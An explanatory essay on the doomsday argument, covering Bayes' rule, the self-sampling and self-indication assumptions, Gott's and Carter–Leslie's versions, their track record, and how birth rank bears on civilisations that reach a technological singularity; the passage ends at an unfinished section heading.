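# The doomsday argument and the number of civilisations that reach and survive a technological singularity

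## What is needed to reason from one's own place in history?

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many people will ever live. By a current estimate, roughly 117 billion people have been born so far, so anyone alive today is near that position in the sequence of human births. That position would be very early if many trillions of people eventually live, but ordinary if humanity ends within a few centuries. Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott, who worked out versions of the argument in the 1980s and 1990s, concluded that a future with many trillions of people is less likely than it would otherwise seem.

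People normally estimate the chance of a catastrophe by studying possible catastrophes. A person's birth date can also be evidence about the future, but only given an assumption about how to treat one's own existence as data, and the conclusion depends heavily on which assumption one picks.

Later writers applied the same reasoning to many civilisations at once, to estimate what share of them pass through a technological singularity and grow large. Whether a civilisation reaches a singularity is easily confused with whether it has a large population afterwards. A person's position in the sequence of births is direct evidence only about the size of the population.

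### Bayes' rule and the urn

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence supposing that the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability to hold afterwards:

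$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_i P(e \mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}$$

The usual illustration is an urn, here with the numbers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, described two urns that look alike. One holds 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin picks one of the urns, someone draws a ball from it at random, and the ball is number 7. The prior for each urn is 1/2. The likelihood of a 7 is 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000,000 for the large one, so

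$$P(\text{small} \mid 7) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\cdot\tfrac12} \approx 0.99999.$$

Even odds have become odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small urn. Any ball from 1 to 10 would have had the same effect as the 7, and a ball numbered 11 or higher would have ruled out the small urn. The prior still matters, because the evidence multiplies the prior odds. Someone who first gave the small urn one chance in a thousand would now give it a probability of about 0.99, while someone who started at one in ten million would end at about 0.01.

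Bostrom adds a character, Mr Simpson, who sees the 7 and insists that the odds are still fifty-fifty. Simpson accepts Bayes' rule and that the coin was fair, but he rejects the likelihoods. The way to persuade him is to ask what chance he would have given to a 7 before looking at the ball, had he known that it came from the ten-ball urn. If he answers "one in ten", he has no good reason to use a different figure now.

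It is much less clear that this solution works for births. Nobody has ever known the relevant facts about the risks to humanity without having some idea of their own place in the order of human births. Bostrom looks for an imaginary situation that would fill this gap but finds none that settles the matter. Nobody drew a person from history, either, as someone drew a ball from the urn. The argument therefore needs a rule to replace the random draw and an account of what corresponds to the balls. The urn also simplifies the original reasoning, and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* sets out a more complicated version meant to be truer to Carter.

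### Observers, birth ranks and reference classes

An observer is any being that could ask where in history it finds itself. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births. Estimates of our rank vary with assumptions about prehistory. Bostrom used 60 billion, while Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, used about 100 billion. The difference hardly matters when comparing two possible totals that are both larger than our rank, just as drawing ball 4 would have supported the small urn exactly as well as drawing ball 7 did.

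The reference class, the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw, is harder because someone has to decide who belongs in it. Bostrom excludes rocks because a rock cannot make a bet or be wrong, and because nobody could be in doubt about whether they were a person or the rock in the next room. Other people do belong, including people of other centuries and people with different genes. When he introduces the idea, Bostrom leaves as borderline cases a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a person who cannot follow the probabilistic reasoning, and a superintelligent computer.

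### Two sampling assumptions

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) stands in for the random draw. Under this rule, one reasons as if one were drawn at random from all the observers in one's reference class who actually exist. In simple cases almost everyone follows it without thinking. Bostrom imagines a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If all hundred prisoners bet that their cells are blue, ninety win.

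Bostrom adopts an example from Leslie that applies the rule across time. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a much later one. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone bet on the earlier one, five thousand would lose and three would win. This holds even though the two groups never coexist and no lottery assigned anyone to a century.

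In both examples the number of observers is fixed in advance. The doomsday argument compares futures that contain different numbers of observers, and there a second assumption competes with SSA. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, is the rule that one should count one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, writes it as an extra factor on the prior:

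$$P(h \mid \text{I exist}) \propto N(h)\,P(h),$$

where $N(h)$ is the total number of observers if $h$ is true. Bostrom originally defined SIA as an addition to SSA. Sandberg gives the wording now common, on which SIA is a complete rule of its own: reason as if one were a random draw from all *possible* observers, weighted by how probable it is that they exist. The arithmetic comes out the same.

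The two rules give different answers to the following problem. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads, it makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see his own beard, but everyone knows the set-up. How confident should a man in one of these rooms be that the coin fell heads?

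Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2. The coin was fair and someone would have existed either way, so he learns nothing new by waking up in a room. Under SIA, the probability is 2/3, because heads creates two observers and tails creates one, so heads gets twice the weight.

Now the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. On tails that was certain. On heads, where one man in two has a black beard, it had a chance of 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

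$$P_{\text{SSA}}(\text{heads} \mid \text{black}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + 1\cdot\tfrac12} = \tfrac13, \qquad P_{\text{SIA}}(\text{heads} \mid \text{black}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + 1\cdot\tfrac13} = \tfrac12.$$

The black beard corresponds to a low birth rank, because everyone in the small world sees one but only some people in the larger world do. A man who reasons by SSA favours the smaller population, while one who reasons by SIA returns to the odds of the coin. Philosophers still dispute which is right.

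Under SSA, unlike SIA, the answer also depends on the reference class. In Olum's example, ten humans are put in ten rooms, and a coin toss decides whether 990 chimpanzees are put in further rooms. One of the humans knows that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wants to know how the coin fell. If her reference class includes chimpanzees, she had only a 1% chance of being in those rooms if the chimpanzees are there, so under SSA she should be 99% confident that they are not. If her reference class excludes chimpanzees, she would be in those rooms either way, and her probability stays at 1/2. So she has to settle a question about chimpanzees' minds to work out how the coin fell, even though she already knows that she is human.

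Under SIA she gets 1/2 either way. *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, an introduction to this kind of reasoning, explains why this holds in general. If a wider definition of "observer" doubles the number of observers on some hypothesis, SIA doubles the weight of that hypothesis, but the chance of being this particular observer halves, so the two changes cancel.

### The singularity and five ways things can go

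A singularity here means a rapid transition after which machines more intelligent than their makers drive technological change. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularise the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once a smarter-than-human intelligence exists, it will invent still smarter successors on ever shorter timescales, and that human forecasts fail beyond that point. He credited the idea of runaway improvement to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of a machine able to design better machines. Vinge also allowed for other routes, such as closer links between people and computers or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

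The probability of a singularity depends on several separate steps. Michael Nielsen's blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, from about 2010, split Vinge's story into human-level machines within a century, rapid self-improvement by those machines, and a transformed world as the result. He multiplied the lowest values he thought a reasonable person could give to each step, then the highest, and got a range from 0.2% to just over 70%. Those figures are old, and the estimate for the first step in particular would be different today. They still show how wide a prior can be before anyone considers birth ranks.

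Vinge left open what would happen to the people who cause a singularity. He discussed the physical extinction of humanity, and also a world in which machines of roughly human ability fill niches under much greater minds. He also considered that computer hardware might level off and the singularity never happen. For a civilisation in general, five outcomes cover most of the possibilities. The table gives each a prior of 20% and an illustrative total of observers, then applies SSA to a birth rank of 117 billion.

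| Outcome | What happens | Total observers (illustrative) | Probability after birth rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early end | The civilisation ends before any singularity | 200 billion | 49.6% |
| Fatal singularity | It reaches a singularity and everything ends, machines included | 200 billion | 49.6% |
| Machine succession | Machines replace their makers and multiply | 200 trillion | 0.05% |
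| Surviving makers | The makers come through a singularity and multiply | 200 trillion | 0.05% |
| Quiet survival | The civilisation lasts but stays small and quiet | 14 trillion | 0.7% |

Bostrom uses the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion for a short and a long human future. Sandberg estimates that 14 trillion lives are still to come if humanity merely survives for 800,000 years as sustainable farmers. The calculation depends on the running total of births, so "small" can be misleading. A population that is modest at every moment can still add up, over a long enough time, to more than a hundred times the number of people born so far.

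The equal priors are arbitrary, and nobody should read the last column as a forecast. Its point is which rows come out the same. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* identifies the step responsible: the probability of having a particular birth rank, given a hypothesis, is set at one divided by the number of observers on that hypothesis. For any two hypotheses whose totals are at least as large as the rank $n$, it follows that

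$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid n)}{P(h_2 \mid n)} = \frac{N(h_2)}{N(h_1)} \cdot \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

The formula uses only each hypothesis's prior and head count. An early end and a fatal singularity have the same head count in the table, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Somebody who thought an early end three times as likely as a fatal singularity would still think so afterwards, even though both had become more likely relative to outcomes with more observers. The overall probability of a singularity may change if most routes through one lead to very large populations, but the birth rank contains no information about what ends a civilisation. That information has to come from elsewhere, for instance from study of the dangers themselves. If outcomes differ in how visible they are from a distance, the empty sky and the Great Filter also become relevant. The Great Filter is whatever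 makes it very improbable that dead matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space.

Machine succession and surviving makers also have equal probabilities, but only because the table counts machines as observers in our reference class. If we exclude machines, the total for machine succession drops to the 200 billion or so makers who lived before the machines took over. Its probability then rises from 0.05% to about 33%, equal to that of an early end or a fatal singularity. The world and the evidence are the same in both calculations; only the reference class differs. In a *FAQ* on the argument, Bostrom accordingly distinguishes two senses of "doomsday". In the technical sense, it is the moment when no members of the reference class remain. If that class is defined narrowly enough, our descendants could bring about doomsday by turning into something more advanced than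 we are.

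## How does the doomsday argument turn a birth rank into a forecast?

Two calculations share the name "doomsday argument". Carter and Leslie use a birth rank to revise an existing estimate of humanity's prospects. Gott derives a range for the total number of people who will ever live from the birth rank alone. In both calculations, a low rank is evidence against very large totals, but the assumptions differ, and the same rank can lead to very different results.

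Carter presented his version in a 1983 lecture but published nothing on it. According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. The physicist Holger Nielsen published a version the same year. Gott arrived at the idea independently, though his article cites both of them. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) claims that assuming only that you are a random intelligent observer is enough to set limits on how long our species will last.

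### Carter and Leslie's version revises a prior

Olum works through an example with Bostrom's two totals, 200 billion people for a short future (S) and 200 trillion for a long one (L). He puts our rank $n$ at about 60 billion, which occurs in both. Under SSA every rank within a given future is equally likely, so the likelihoods are

$$P(n \mid S) = \frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}, \qquad P(n \mid L) = \frac{1}{2\times10^{14}}.$$

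The rank is 1,000 times likelier in the short future. Putting that into Bayes' rule gives

$$P(S \mid n) = \frac{P(S)}{P(S) + 10^{-3}\,P(L)}.$$

Suppose that someone has studied the dangers and gives the short future a prior of 1%. The result is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.91.$$

The odds have moved from 99 to 1 against the short future to about 10 to 1 in its favour. As with the urn, the result depends on the prior. Bostrom starts with a 5% probability of the short future and gets 98%, while a prior of one in a million would give only 0.1%.

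Leslie accepted this, and treated the argument as a shift in probability that doesn't predict a date. He also thought people could lower the risk, for instance by pushing for nuclear disarmament or building a warning system for meteors. In Olum's example, measures that cut the prior probability of the short future from 1% to 0.1% would lower its final probability from 91% to 50%.

Nothing requires there to be only two futures. For a whole range of possible totals $N$, the rule is

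$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{P(N)}{N} \quad \text{for } N \ge n,$$

with zero probability for any total below $n$. This also shows why the calculation can't do without a prior. The factor $1/N$ only compares one total with another. Someone who tried to avoid the question by giving every total the same weight, without limit, would find that the weights $1/N$ add up to infinity, so no probabilities come out at all. The prior has to come from elsewhere, and it has to reflect everything one knows about humanity's prospects except one's birth rank.

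The factor $1/N$ also needs to be justified. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive it in two steps for an imaginary reasoner, Alice, defined by everything she knows about herself, including her rank $n$. Alice exists only if there is a person at rank $n$ and that person has all her other characteristics. The probability of such a match is tiny; call it $\varepsilon$. Given that she exists, the probability that she is the one doing the reasoning is $1/N$. The product is $\varepsilon/N$ if $N \ge n$ and zero otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ cancels when the probabilities are normalised because it is the same for every total.

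Brewer and colleagues treat the "draw" as only a way of describing ignorance. In the Monty Hall problem, where a prize lies behind one of three doors, people give each door a probability of 1/3 without supposing that a random device placed the prize. Brewer and colleagues imagine a programmer who writes software to analyse its user's memories. If the world contains $N$ observers, the programmer can't predict which one will run it.

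The sampling step is the disputed part. The statistician Radford Neal leaves it out, and a birth rank then only rules out totals smaller than itself. Adopting SIA has the same effect, because the extra weight it gives to larger populations cancels the $1/N$.

### Gott's version has a prior too

Gott's reasoning looks simpler. Let $f = n/N$ be the fraction of all human births that have happened by the time of one's own. If one is a random human, $f$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 95% chance that $f$ is greater than 0.05, which is the same as saying that

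$$N < 20n.$$

With 117 billion births so far, the total number of births, past and future, would have a 95% chance of being below 2.34 trillion. More generally, the chance that the total exceeds $x$ times the births so far is $1/x$.

Jack Murtagh, writing for *Scientific American* in 2026, excludes both ends of the range of possible birth ranks and uses the middle half. If 117 billion births are between 25% and 75% of the total, the total is between 156 and 468 billion. That leaves between 39 and 351 billion births, which would take between 295 and 2,659 years at the present rate of 132 million a year. The table also gives his 80% range and a 95% range calculated the same way.

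| Probability | Total births | Years until the last birth, at 132 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 156 billion to 468 billion | 295 to 2,659 |
| 80% | 130 billion to 1.17 trillion | 98 to 7,977 |
| 95% | 120 billion to 4.68 trillion | 23 to about 34,600 |

No prior appears anywhere in this, which is much of its appeal. But there is a gap. The fraction $f$ is uniform for somebody who doesn't know their rank. The forecast needs it to remain uniform after they learn that the rank is 117 billion, and that happens only under a particular prior. If $P(N) \propto 1/N$, Carter and Leslie's rule makes the posterior proportional to $1/N^2$, and

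$$P(N > xn \mid n) = \frac{\int_{xn}^{\infty} N^{-2}\,dN}{\int_{n}^{\infty} N^{-2}\,dN} = \frac{1}{x},$$

which is exactly Gott's result. When critics pointed out that he had left out the prior, Gott adopted this one, which statisticians call a vague or Jeffreys prior. It gives equal weight to every factor of ten: a total between 1 and 10 trillion is as likely beforehand as one between 10 and 100 trillion.

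Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, illustrates the reasoning with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in a town of unknown size, sees tram number 100 first, and wants to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys's prior gives an even chance that there are 200 or more. Assuming that the tram has an even chance of being in the first half of the fleet gives the same result.

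That is a sensible guess for a town the traveller knows nothing about, but Olum objects that we know more than that about almost everything in ordinary life. The prior has no upper end, so its probabilities don't add up to 1 unless one imposes a limit. For durations, Gott suggested $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ years. With that limit, a newly built wall has about one chance in a million of lasting between 1 and 100,000 years, which nobody believes.

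Humanity's future also differs from an unknown tram fleet. Olum thinks a sensible estimate of it has two peaks, because we may destroy ourselves fairly soon, but if we don't, we may well settle the galaxy and last a very long time. A prior that spreads its weight evenly over every factor of ten cannot represent these two peaks. For someone with a birth rank of 60 billion, Gott's rule gives a 0.03% chance that humanity reaches 200 trillion people. In Olum's example, someone who starts out 99% sure of the long future and applies the full doomsday shift still gives it a 9% chance.

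Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonisation would multiply the population about a billionfold. He also considered the suggestion that computers or genetic engineering might produce intelligent successors who outlast us, and asked why, in that case, he was not already one of them. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on his prior as well as on our birth rank, so someone can accept SSA and still reject the figure.

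### Births, years or moments of experience

Gott's original forecast was in years. He took our species to be 200,000 years old and concluded with 95% confidence that it would last at least 5,100 more years but less than 7.8 million. Counting births instead lowers the upper limit to about 35,000 years.

Under SSA, the random draw is from people, who are not spread evenly through time. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, places the median birth so far at around AD 180. Half of all births have therefore happened in the last 1% of those 200,000 years, so a randomly chosen person is much more likely to come from that period than a randomly chosen year is. Bostrom therefore measures time on a "population clock" that advances by one tick at each birth, so that a random person is equally likely to be at any tick.

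The doomsday argument forecasts how many more people will be born, and converting that number into years requires a population forecast. Bostrom's example assumes 60 billion births so far and a steady population of 12 billion people who each live 80 years. Humanity would then have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years. If the population fell drastically instead, or people lived much longer, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years. An early birth rank is therefore easier to reconcile with a small, long-lived civilisation than with a large one.

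Bostrom also proposed a strong self-sampling assumption, on which one reasons as if one's present *moment* of experience were a random draw from all such moments. A person who lives for 80 years then counts for far more than one who dies in infancy. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), another LessWrong post, applies this assumption to human history. For most of history, so many children died that life expectancy at birth was not much above ten years, so counting births gives the distant past a great deal of weight. Measured in person-years, over 20% of all human experience up to 2012 had happened since 1900.

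The post estimates that humans have lived between 1 and 2 trillion person-years so far. If a similar amount is still to come, it would last 7 billion people roughly 200 years, or today's 8.3 billion between 120 and 240 years. Applying the same crude assumption to births, with 100 billion so far and 150 million a year, gives about 700 years.

Person-years are easier to estimate than births because they require only the size of the population at each date, whereas counting births also requires birth rates for prehistory, which nobody knows well. A commenter on the post objected that if lifespans are relevant, then so are murder rates, missile defences and bioweapons research, which all have more to do with survival. That is a fair complaint about any forecast with no real prior. In Carter and Leslie's version, such facts belong in the prior, and the choice between births and moments affects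 only how far the argument shifts the probabilities.

### How good is the track record?

Gott's best-known success concerns the Berlin Wall. He visited it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. If so, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its existence, which meant it would last for another third to three times its current age. He told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

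This is weak evidence for the method. Gott published the forecast in 1993, after the wall had fallen, and a forecast that had missed would probably not have become a famous anecdote. Even without that selection, one correct forecast with a 50% range would be little support for the method.

Gott has better evidence. On the day his 1993 article came out, he listed all 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. He also took the 313 heads of state and government in power on that day. Assuming that none stayed in office past the age of 100, he counted 295 correct forecasts, 17 wrong ones and one still undecided. He could not have chosen only the successful cases afterwards for either list, and the success rate for the second was very close to the predicted 95%.

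The limits are easy to satisfy, though, because they are so far apart. They run from a thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times it, a factor of 1,521. For Bill Clinton, then 127 days into his presidency, the rule gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. An estimate based on the constitutional rules and the records of earlier presidents gave between 226 and 2,796. He served another 2,795. Gott acknowledges that such data will often give a narrower range, and recommends his rule mainly for cases where there are none.

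More fundamentally, the overall score proves little because Gott's rule can be right about a group without giving the right odds for a member whose age we know. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that in any large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. A forecast for something whose age we know needs information about how long such things last.

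Caves offered to bet on this. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each of the six, he offered Gott $1,000 at two to one that the dog would not live to twice its age. If Gott's rule applied to each dog, Gott could expect to gain $3,000. Gott declined, saying that he didn't do bets. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had lived to twice its age. Gott replied that the rule should work for a random dog, or for all 24 taken together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. That is true, but in saying so he conceded much of Caves's point. We know our birth rank, so we are in the same position as someone who knows the dog's age.

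Caves also points out that Gott's calculation ignores the greater chance of finding a long-lasting thing in progress than a brief one. For someone who arrives at a random time, this chance is proportional to the thing's total duration $T$, which cancels the factor of $1/T$ from finding it at one particular age. Learning the age then rules out shorter durations but leaves the relative probabilities of longer ones unchanged. Olum gives the example of a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Its chance of decaying in the next hour is the same however old it is, and Gott's method would get this wrong.

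After this correction, Gott's rule holds only if the prior is proportional to $1/T^2$. Olum compared this prior with the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, the distribution of their running times roughly followed $1/T^{1.7}$. The rule's two errors therefore nearly cancel for long-running shows, and it does fairly well. It does worse for new shows. Gott's rule gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the chance was 78%.

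Gott replied that the correction works only for somebody who knows the typical scale of the thing in question. He argued that if the scale is unknown and has a vague prior, weighting by duration still leaves a vague prior. He cited an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of unfamiliar geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems reasonable to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. Caves would not object much, since he too recommends Gott's rule when one can identify no timescale. In practice they differ over how much we know about the case at hand, and we know a good deal more about humanity than the astronaut does about the geysers.

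These successes do not carry over straightforwardly to birth ranks. Gott could have visited Berlin before the wall was built or after it fell, so finding it standing was evidence of a sort, but nobody can have a human birth rank outside human history. SSA and SIA differ on whether one's own existence is evidence in the same way, and more data on Broadway closures cannot settle that question.

### What earlier generations would have forecast

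A more direct test is to run the argument from earlier dates. The 2026 LessWrong essay does this for several dates, using estimates of how many people had lived by each one.

| Date of forecast | Births so far | Births a year | Even chance of the end by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 BC | 25 billion | 8.6 million, growing | 219 BC |
| AD 180 | 58.3 billion | 19.2 million | AD 3210 |
| AD 1200 | 81.6 billion | 27 million | AD 4220 |
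| 1965 | 60 billion (an older estimate) | 120 million, growing 2% a year | 2085 |
| 2005 | 114 billion | 137 million | 2835 |
| 2026 | 118 billion | 132 million | 2919 |

The essay concludes that the forecasts were mostly reasonable and mostly pointed to a long future. The dates are not quite comparable, because two rows assume growing births and the others assume a constant rate. With a constant rate, the forecast from 2000 BC moves to about AD 900, which humanity has also outlived. In births, however, the forecast is the same in every row, with as many people still to be born as had been born by then. The farmer of AD 180 would have expected a total of 116.6 billion births. By the essay's figures, humanity has just exceeded that total, more than a thousand years before the date in the table, because births came much faster than he could have known.

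The farmer of 2000 BC did worse. There have now been 4.7 times as many births as there had been by his day. Gott's rule gave that a 21% chance, so the miss is unremarkable. People at the very beginning would have done worse still. Someone with birth rank one million would have been 95% confident that no more than 20 million people would ever live. Murtagh calls this the caveman objection: there is little reason to trust the method now if it fails so badly in hindsight.

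Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads some of the people who use it. A person born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the world's countries, and had no initial view about which had more people, would conclude that Monaco was probably more populous than the United States. The reasoning would be sound, but the conclusion would be false because the person happened to be born in an unusually small country. Likewise, whatever the total number of humans who ever live, the first 5% will wrongly believe that it is below 20 times their birth rank, and the other 95% will be right.

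This answers the caveman objection, but it also means that the historical record can't support the argument. The 95% success rate follows from arithmetic and would hold however long humanity lasted, so it isn't evidence of whether we are in the first 5% of humans.

For the present, the essay calculates an 8% chance of extinction by 2100. Domain experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave 6%, but the essay acknowledges that some of them had taken the doomsday argument into account, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

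### Does the argument forecast its own refutation?

If Gott's rule applies to walls and governments, it might also apply to theories. In 1997 Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne, who had earlier helped to use the rule to forecast the fall of Britain's Conservative government, applied it to the doomsday argument. The argument is far younger than humanity, and by one calculation it has only a 4.4% chance of surviving another 500 years of criticism, while humanity has a 0.25% chance of dying out in that time. That leaves about a 95% chance that people will be around to see the argument refuted, so anybody who believes the rule should expect the argument to turn out wrong. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, made a similar objection, though Monton later defended Gott's reasoning with Kierland.

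The objection assumes that we know nothing about a theory except its age. But we can also check an argument for mistakes, and someone who has checked a proof doesn't lose confidence in it because it was published last week. There are also plenty of records of how long scientific claims survive, so Gott himself would prefer those data to an estimate based on age alone. The objection is even weaker against Carter and Leslie's version, because whatever we learn by checking the reasoning goes into the prior.

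Another problem with applying the doomsday argument to itself is that people can stop believing an argument without refuting it. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody by the essayist Gwern, counts 44 earlier mentions of the doomsday argument on LessWrong in the 16 years since the site began. By Gott's reasoning, there should be about 44 more, ending around 2041. Gwern then found that Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, had made a similar calculation in 2018. Turchin took 1993 as the start of serious belief in the argument and got 2043. If the mentions stop in the 2040s, the cause could be a refutation, human extinction or a loss of interest.

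## Does the fact that we exist cancel the argument?

Anyone who applies SSA to a birth rank takes their own existence for granted and considers only their place in the sequence. The main objection to the doomsday argument is that existing is evidence too. If 200 trillion people ever live, there are a thousand times as many people one could be as if only 200 billion do. Under SIA, existing therefore favours the larger total, which exactly cancels the effect of the birth rank.

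The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised the objection in 1992. In his notes to the *Preprint archive*, a list of papers on this kind of reasoning, Bostrom says he believes Dieks was first, but that his paper didn't explain the idea very clearly or include the calculation. The physicists Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page supplied the calculation in 1994, as did the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, apparently independently, in 1999. Olum went further, trying to answer the objections to SIA in a paper published in a journal in 2002. Dieks has strong reservations about the assumption, but Bostrom calls him a "closet supporter" because the priors he recommends have the same effect.

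### How the two factors cancel

In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom describes the idea as there being more "slots for you to be born into" if more people live. To see the effect, go back to Olum's two futures, 200 billion people (S) and 200 trillion (L), with a prior of 1% for the short one. SIA multiplies each prior by the number of people in that future:

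$$P(S \mid \text{I exist}) = \frac{2\times10^{11}\cdot 0.01}{2\times10^{11}\cdot 0.01 + 2\times10^{14}\cdot 0.99} \approx 0.00001.$$

Someone who knew only that they existed would now be almost certain of the long future. Then they learn that their rank is about 60 billion. With the same likelihoods as before,

$$P(S \mid n) = \frac{\frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}\cdot 2\times10^{11}\cdot 0.01}{\frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}\cdot 2\times10^{11}\cdot 0.01 + \frac{1}{2\times10^{14}}\cdot 2\times10^{14}\cdot 0.99} = 0.01.$$

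The 1% has come back. The table compares this with the calculation under SSA, where existing makes no difference.

| What the person has taken into account | Short against long, under SSA | Short against long, under SIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the known dangers | 1 to 99 (1%) | 1 to 99 (1%) |
| That they exist | 1 to 99 (1%) | 1 to 99,000 (0.001%) |
| Their birth rank | 1,000 to 99 (91%) | 1 to 99 (1%) |

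The sizes of the two futures make no difference. For any total $N$ at least as large as the rank $n$,

$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{1}{N}\cdot N \cdot P(N) = P(N).$$

Under SIA, a birth rank only rules out totals that humanity has already passed. If we estimate from nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks that humanity has a 30% chance of an early end, the estimate stays at 30% after we account for birth rank.

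The forum post *Doomsday, Sampling Assumptions, and Bayes* explains this without algebra. Every possible future that reaches the 60 billionth human contains exactly one person with that rank. Someone who knows they have that rank could therefore be only one person in each of those futures, however many people are born later. More generally, SIA favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it puts in exactly one's own position, with the same evidence. People born after us don't add to that number, but people in distant parts of the universe might, and that possibility creates problems for SIA.

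### Are possible people like people in a waiting room?

SIA needs a better justification than that it cancels an unwelcome conclusion. Olum defends it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and makes ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and you find that yours is one of the first ten.

The reasoning is the same as for the bearded men. Under SSA, seeing a low number raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 99%, and under SIA, from about 1% to 1/2. If God had made both groups, everyone would agree that you should at first expect to be in the large one and, after seeing a low number, think you are equally likely to be in either. The disagreement is about whether people who might have existed count in the same way as people who do.

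Olum compares the coin toss with two experiments on volunteers, each placed in a separate numbered room. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and draws volunteers at random from a very large pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is then good evidence for tails, and a low room number brings the odds back to even. In the second, she has promised that you will take part whichever way the coin falls. Being picked is then no evidence either way, so a low room number makes heads 99% likely, and the doomsday argument works.

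He thinks real life resembles the random draw. The promise makes your position special, because at most nine other volunteers could have had the same promise, and if the coin lands tails, most of the thousand people in rooms had none. But everyone in God's rooms has the same information and can reason in the same way. To treat your own case as the guaranteed one, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist, while most of the other people in a large world were not. Replying that you do exist doesn't help, because the volunteers in the random draw can say that too.

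This is a good argument against giving oneself special treatment, but the pool of volunteers is a weak point because they existed before the experimenter chose any of them, whereas nobody exists before being born. Bostrom calls Bartha and Hitchcock's version the "disembodied souls approach", a name that reflects this worry. A supporter of SSA can say that no earlier self was waiting to be born, so there was no lucky selection to explain.

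Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, tries to answer this worry with a thought experiment about a vast number of eggs, each of which would become a particular person if it hatched. Either all of them hatch or only a few million do. Someone who has hatched seems entitled to conclude that they all did, particularly if each possible person had a few seconds inside the egg to think about the odds. Adelstein argues that neither those few seconds nor the eggs themselves can make a difference to how one should reason. People who object to the waiting room will probably object to the eggs too, again because each egg gives a possible person an identity before that person exists.

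Another of Olum's arguments doesn't require a pool. Suppose that tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number, which you know. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2 whether heads produces a million people or just one, but it drops to zero if heads produces nobody, since you exist. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people heads produces gets smaller. It is odd, though not contradictory, that under SSA the difference between one person and none matters so much when the difference between one and a million doesn't matter at all.

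### Dice, deer and the chance of a 47

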